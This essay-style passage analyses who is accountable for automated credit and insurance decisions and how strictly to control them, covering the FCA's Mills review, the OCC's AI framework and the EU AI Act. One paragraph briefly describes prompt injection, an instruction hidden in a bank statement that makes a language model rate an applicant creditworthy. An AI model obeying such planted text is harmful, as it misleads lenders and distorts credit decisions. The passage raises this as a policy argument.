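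In 2018 Wells Fargo, a large American bank, had to remedy wrong decisions caused by a calculation error in its underwriting software. The error had led it to refuse or fail to offer easier mortgage terms to borrowers in difficulty. The bank first reported about 625 affected customers, but a wider review raised the number to about 870, of whom 545 had lost their homes to foreclosure. The errors went back to 2010. Software helped the bank identify the affected customers, but many had lost their homes years earlier.

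Regulators can sometimes correct human decisions in bulk too. British car dealers used to earn more commission if they charged a customer more interest, until the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) banned the practice in 2021. In October 2025 the FCA proposed compensation for unfair commission arrangements on about 14 million car-finance agreements, averaging about £700 each. It didn't have to establish what each dealer had been thinking, because the commission terms were on record. Human errors are slow to correct mainly when they depend on unrecorded judgements.

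### Who has to answer for a model?

Software has no legal personality, so it cannot be sued or prosecuted. In Britain, the lender or insurer is held responsible first. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI on 19 October 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) confirms that these examples cover tools from outside suppliers and AI built into other software. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) takes the regulator's message to be that firms cannot pass responsibility to vendors or algorithms.

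Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named people within a firm responsible. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent rule breaches in the areas it covers. According to a partner quoted in TLT's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026), boards and senior managers are as accountable for customers' outcomes when a machine produces them as when a person does.

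Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, examined whether this arrangement can continue as AI becomes more autonomous. The FCA's board commissioned the review, which drew on 140 written submissions. It describes five roles for people, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who watches a system act within set limits. Between them are the collaborator, the consultant (who decides after the AI makes a recommendation) and the approver (who authorises what the AI has prepared).

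Mills concludes that the Senior Managers Regime works well when people act as operators, collaborators or consultants, but that oversight is harder when they act as approvers. When they act as observers, accountability remains formally clear, but a manager may struggle to show that anybody had meaningful control. No firm asked for a different regime, though several respondents wanted clearer guidance on which steps count as reasonable. Mills recommends that the FCA provide this guidance and monitor how far firms move towards autonomy. The review also argues that personal liability is useful in a race to adopt AI, because a company may treat fines as a cost of growth.

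This assessment may be too optimistic about the consultant stage. In the European Commission's experiment, a biased model shifted people's choices even though they made the final decision and often disagreed with the model. A manager could be clearly accountable for such decisions without knowing that the model was influencing them.

The consultancy Jaywing objects that lenders carry the liability for models they can't fully audit or control, and that a vendor can undo earlier validation by changing a model overnight. It also notes that a highly autonomous system may produce the evidence that its own decisions were fair. These difficulties are real, but they don't excuse the lender. The lender chose the model and vendor, while the applicant had no say in either. The lender also profits from the model and can refuse to buy from a vendor that won't give notice of changes.

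In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority used the regime to fine the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 over the failed transfer of its computer systems in 2018. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised the company doing the work. The case did not involve AI or lending decisions, but the same reasoning would apply to a manager who bought a scoring model and never checked it.

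A firm also has to know who is responsible. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When risks emerged, staff at these firms had no clear way to raise them or challenge decisions. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees each model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using it.

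The FCA is adding six of the review's seven recommendations to its current work, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). It is not asking for new powers yet, but its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, Legal 500 reports. If firms report near-misses honestly, the FCA could warn other lenders that use the same model.

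### Can the vendor be held responsible?

An applicant usually has no contract with the vendor that built the model, so she has to claim against the lender. The lender can try to recover its costs from the vendor if their contract allows it. British financial regulators mostly don't supervise vendors, but the Treasury can bring one under direct oversight if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A small vendor whose scorecard leads lenders to wrongly refuse a few thousand people would be unlikely to qualify.

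SCHUFA shows one way the law can apply directly to a supplier, and American housing law provides another. Tenants in Massachusetts who used housing vouchers sued SafeRent, a company that scores rental applicants for landlords, alleging that its scores discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, much as SCHUFA had argued that lenders did. In 2023 a judge allowed the Fair Housing Act claims against SafeRent to proceed. The company settled for about $2.3 million in 2024 without admitting liability, so no court decided whether the scores were unlawful.

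The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but a refused loan normally causes none of these. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

### The last person to touch the case

If the lender can't recover money from the vendor, it may try to blame one of its own employees. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, but here the employee's reputation suffers and the system's is protected.

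Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers because its Horizon accounting software showed money missing. The managers could not inspect the software. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could produce false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning convictions in England and Wales. The managers were not reviewing decisions made by the software, so although the case shows how severe misplaced blame can be, it doesn't establish how common it is in lending.

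Blame of this kind may also weaken oversight. Lawyers writing for Mondaq argue that people intervene when they feel a process is theirs. Opaque systems weaken that feeling, as does dividing responsibility among technology, risk and compliance teams. An underwriter who expects blame whatever she does has even less reason to speak up.

The last person to handle a decision is sometimes at fault. An underwriter who had the applicant's payslip, enough time to read it and the authority to approve the loan can't blame the score for a refusal based on "unverified income". But if her manager gave her two minutes per file and counted every override against her, the manager should be held responsible for the pace and the bank for the incentives. An investigator therefore needs records of what she could see, how long she had, and what happened to colleagues who overrode the score.

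## Matching the strictness of controls to the risk

Detailed records, second readers and planted test files all cost money, so lenders and insurers cannot apply every control to every decision. They need a way to choose which decisions to control most tightly.

### Five criteria

Five features of a decision could settle this:

- Consequence: the harm that a wrong decision does to the person it concerns. Refusing to pay for a burnt-down house does far more harm than refusing a store card.
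- Reversibility: how much of that harm somebody can later undo. A bank can restore a card limit in a minute, but it can't return a home it has repossessed and sold.
- Volume: how many decisions go out before anyone could notice a fault and stop it.
- Autonomy: how much a system does without a person acting.
- Shared error: how far one fault affects many similar cases, as when a model misjudges every self-employed applicant.

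They don't all call for the same kind of control. By the earlier formula, checking a decision is worthwhile if e × d × h > c, where e is the error rate, d the share of errors the check catches, h the harm of each and c the cost of the check. The number of decisions doesn't appear, because reading twice as many files costs twice as much. But testing a whole system costs roughly the same amount, K, however many decisions it makes. Over n decisions, a test is worthwhile if

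n × e × d × h > K

Suppose 1% of automated card limits are wrong, each error costs the customer £50, and a check catches half of the errors. Having an employee check one limit saves 25p on average, much less than the employee's time costs. A test that lets developers fix half the errors saves £250,000 a year if the system sets a million limits. If 5% of business loan decisions are wrong, each error costs £500,000, and a second reader catches 40% of the errors, each second reading saves £10,000 on average.

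Thorough testing is warranted when a system makes many decisions and can repeat the same error across them. The risk of severe and irreversible harm is a reason for a person to review the individual case before the decision takes effect.

Autonomy matters because it removes people who might catch errors. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, argued in 2024 that the risks of weak controls rise steeply as AI moves from supplying information to people, to working alongside them, to acting for them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024). This is plausible, but autonomy alone is a poor criterion for setting controls. An agent that can only approve small claims may do less harm than a tool that recommends refusals to a doctor who signs each one in 1.2 seconds.

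In a simple sum of harm, 10,000 people who lose £5 each count the same as one person who loses £50,000. A lender or insurer should therefore set a separate limit on the harm to any one person, whatever the total.

### The OCC's framework

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for examiners assessing how banks use AI. It uses the federal government's new term, "super intelligence", which covers even ordinary tools such as software that summarises documents. The OCC (2026) discloses in a footnote that it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

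The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse increase. These consequences matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

The framework has 16 components, grouped under six pillars:

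| Pillar | What examiners consider |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the bank permits the system to do |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit for purpose |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain and repair a failure while critical business continues |
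| Assurance | What evidence there is that the controls still work |

It also sorts uses of AI into four tiers, which Crowell & Moring set out as follows (shortened here):

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly with at least some autonomy; hard to reverse; high impact | Real-time credit decisions, autonomous payments |
| 2, high | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision, while a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, messages an agent sends to customers |
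| 3, moderate | Supports decisions that a person must approve; reversible | Summarising documents for credit memoranda |
| 4, low | No customer or financial data; no direct action | General questions from employees |

The same kind of tool can appear in more than one tier. Coding help is normally in the fourth tier, but help with changes to the bank's internal code or data access is in the second.

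According to Steptoe, the tiers take account of seven factors: the consequence of the decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance (whether the bank built the system or bought it). Volume is not among them. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) mentions it separately, as one consideration in deciding how closely people should be involved. Leaving volume out of the tiers is a weakness, because high volume is a reason to test the system even where no employee could read the individual cases.

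Another problem with the tiers is that human oversight counts as both a control and a reason to require fewer controls. A bank whose underwriting tool is in the second tier could require a signature on every recommendation and argue that the tool now belongs in the third. The OCC partly anticipates this by warning against reducing the human role to "a nominal click", and Crowell & Moring advise banks that they may have to provide evidence of the oversight they rely on. It would be safer to classify each use as if nobody reviewed it, then give credit only for errors that reviewers demonstrably catch. If reviewers catch 40% of planted errors, for example, most of the original risk remains.

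### What examiners can do with it

The OCC's framework is a resource for examiners and creates no new duties for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and that examiners should adapt their work to the size and complexity of a community bank. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the wording is mostly permissive, about what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

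Mayer Brown infers that the harms to weigh include those to customers and markets as well as to the bank. The April 2026 guidance on model risk is narrower, defining that risk by its financial consequences. Examiners' main formal tool is the "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank must correct something. But since 2 November, the OCC has been able to issue one only for an actual breach of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk.

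Suppose a large bank, relying on a model, wrongly refuses 1,000 creditworthy applicants but doesn't discriminate or misstate its reasons. If each loan would have earned £700 in profit, the bank loses £700,000, which is trivial for it. An examiner could raise the problem informally but might have no grounds for a formal finding, however much the applicants lost.

### Boards and risk categories

According to the OCC, banks should manage AI within existing risk categories such as credit, compliance and operational risk, and examiners should not treat it as a separate category. Banks also needn't define a separate "risk appetite" (the amount of a given risk that the board is willing to accept) for AI.

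A good argument against a separate category is that it might encourage the credit department to leave the model's mistakes to the technology department.

One fault can affect several categories without looking serious in any of them. Suppose a bank uses the same supplier's language model to draft credit memoranda, answer customers and sort fraud alerts, and reports a problem to its board only when errors in one of these categories exceed 100 a month. If a bad update causes 80 errors in each category in a month, the board doesn't hear that one fault has caused 240 errors. The OCC recognises that AI risk can spread across categories, but expressly says it does not mean to imply that banks must add it up.

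Its position on boards is also looser than it first appears. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the board and senior management "may establish" a risk appetite for AI. This is consistent with the statement that they need not have one, but it gives directors little idea of when one would be useful.

A separate risk appetite is probably unnecessary. The board mainly needs to know which important decisions depend on the same model or supplier, and how quickly the bank could manage without it. The OCC suggests but does not require an inventory that links each use to its owner and provider. A bank that keeps one would have most of this information.

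### The EU's list

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its high-risk rules apply only to systems that count as AI and are used for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk. In lending and insurance, the only listed uses are assessing individuals' creditworthiness and assessing and pricing risk in life and health insurance. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records, test for accuracy and security, and design for the human oversight that Article 14 requires.

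Several related uses are outside these two categories:

- loans to companies, although a sole trader is an individual;
- detecting financial fraud, and calculating how much capital a bank or insurer must hold;
- motor and home insurance;
- paying or refusing private insurance claims.

The Act also exempts tools that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as copying documents into a standard template, if they pose no significant risk. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, such as credit scorers. Software that follows rules written entirely by people generally doesn't count as AI.

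The delay mentioned earlier pushed the start of the duties for listed uses back 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a bank has some reason to launch early and avoid changing the model. But a credit model needs updating when its applicants change. The GDPR and the EBA's lending guidelines apply in the meantime.

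### Rules tied to consequences or to technology

Banks and their American supervisors tend to favour technology-neutral rules, which apply whatever technology a bank uses. In April 2025 Rodney Hood, then acting head of the OCC, said that AI should fall under the same risk-based, technology-neutral principles as other banking activities, according to Mondaq's *OCC's Hood Emphasized AI Oversight And Inclusion In Financial Services*. Participants in a May 2026 roundtable held by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American regulators, also asked for technology-neutral rules (FSOC, 2026).

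Controls should depend on the risk of a decision rather than the technology used to make it, mainly because an applicant suffers the same harm whatever software refused her. Rules based on technology are also easier to avoid. If a bank must validate a decision tree but not a list of fixed conditions, it can copy the tree's main branches into a list and skip the validation, while refusing almost the same people. Definitions of technology also become outdated quickly, and they can impose strict controls on an advanced tool that does nothing important.

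One argument for technology-based rules is that systems fail in different ways. For example, someone can hide an instruction in a bank statement that makes a language model treat the applicant as creditworthy, an attack called prompt injection. A loan officer would ignore the same sentence or report it. If a rule mentioned only consequences, every bank would have to discover such differences itself.

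A list is also easier to enforce. A lender knows whether its credit scorer is on the EU's list, whereas a sliding scale lets the lender judge the consequences of its own product, which it has an incentive to understate.

New technology can also justify stricter control because nobody knows its error rate yet. If an insurer tests a new agent on 50 old claims and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 6%. Until it has tested the agent on more claims, the insurer should choose controls that would be adequate at 6%. It can relax them if the larger test goes well, which a fixed legal category doesn't easily allow.

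These arguments are mostly compatible, because different systems can have the same limit on harm but different tests, as people and models can. The OCC comes close to this approach in principle, but less so in scope. Its framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, and the April guidance, which covers other models, excludes fixed rules. The framework therefore covers the simple rules-based agent in the OCC's example only if that system counts as an agent, even though its consequences would be the same either way.

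### Four decisions

The five criteria can be tried on four decisions. The table estimates the harm from one plausible fault, with invented figures:

remaining harm = cases affected × harm per case × (1 − share put right later)

Volume, shared error and the time before somebody stops the fault determine the number of cases.

| Decision | Cases affected | Harm per case | Put right later | Remaining harm |
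|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer's small loan | 60 in three years | £2,000 | 10% | £108,000 |
| Automated card limit | 3,000 in one month | £50 | 80% | £30,000 |
| Committee's business loan | 1 | £500,000 | 0% | £500,000 |
| AI agent refusing home-insurance claims | 720 in two months | £5,000 | 50% | £1.8 million |

The order depends on the figures. If each wrong card limit cost the customer £180, for instance because rent payments failed, the second row would equal the first.

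**The loan officer** misreads self-employed people's accounts and wrongly refuses 20 applicants a year. Existing rules limit how much she can lend, require her to be trained and, in America, require her bank to state its real reasons for a refusal. None of the rules described so far requires the bank to measure how often she is wrong. Reading a sample of files is probably enough to check one officer. But if 50 officers learned the same mistake from one training manual, the harm would be £5.4 million, three times that of the claims agent. A bank would have to validate a model that could do this much damage, but no comparable rule covers the manual.

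Few customers need a person to review their card limit before it is set, but the bank should test the system before launch and check its totals daily. American supervisors treat the system according to its method, even when different methods would set the same limit for the same customer. A generative agent that sets limits in real time would be in the top tier of the OCC's framework. A tree-based model comes under the April guidance if the bank is large enough. A fixed rule doesn't come under that guidance, and most likely doesn't come under the framework either.

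The EU's AI Act sets no minimum credit amount, so a system that grants a €300 limit is subject to the same high-risk requirements as one that decides on mortgages. For small limits, these requirements are stricter than the criteria would justify. Raising a limit deserves more caution than cutting one, because a customer may spend the extra credit, and lowering the limit again doesn't cancel the debt. An examiner could consider this difference under the OCC's reversibility factor, but the Act's high-risk list doesn't distinguish between raising and cutting limits.

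Suppose a generative tool leaves a lawsuit out of a credit memorandum, and the committee approves a loan that loses £500,000. The rules for the tool are too lenient in this case. The OCC lists summarising documents for a credit memorandum as an example of moderate risk, on the assumption that somebody must approve the result and can reverse it. But reversing the decision does little good once the borrower has spent the money, and committee members who all read the same draft are a weak check. The AI Act's high-risk list also excludes loans to companies.

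The OCC's component on purpose would help if the bank took it seriously. Mayer Brown quotes the suggestion that a tool approved for internal research may need another review before it becomes "decision-relevant". The bank in Legal 500's scenario never did this review. Loan size should count too, so that a tool drafting memoranda for £5 million loans gets more testing than one drafting them for £50,000 loans.

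**The claims agent** refuses 12 valid claims a day for damage from burst pipes and fires, and nobody notices until complaints build up. Under the criteria, it calls for the strictest control of the four because a refusal can leave a household unable to repair its home, many people never appeal, and the agent repeats the same misreading of the policy in every similar claim. An insurer could let the agent pay claims and gather documents but require a person with the full file to make each refusal.

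The rules are weakest when an AI agent refuses a home insurance claim. The OCC supervises banks, so its framework doesn't apply to insurers. California's ban on refusals by software applies to medical care, not to home claims such as one for a burst pipe. In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR would normally let the policyholder ask for a person to intervene, but only once the agent has refused her. The AI Act's high-risk duties would apply to the model that set the price of her health insurance but not to an agent that refused her home claim.

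The European Commission can add uses to the Act's list. It must consider several factors, including how autonomously a system acts, how many people it could harm and how easily someone could correct the result. Based on those factors, the case for including claim refusals is at least as strong as the case for including health insurance pricing.
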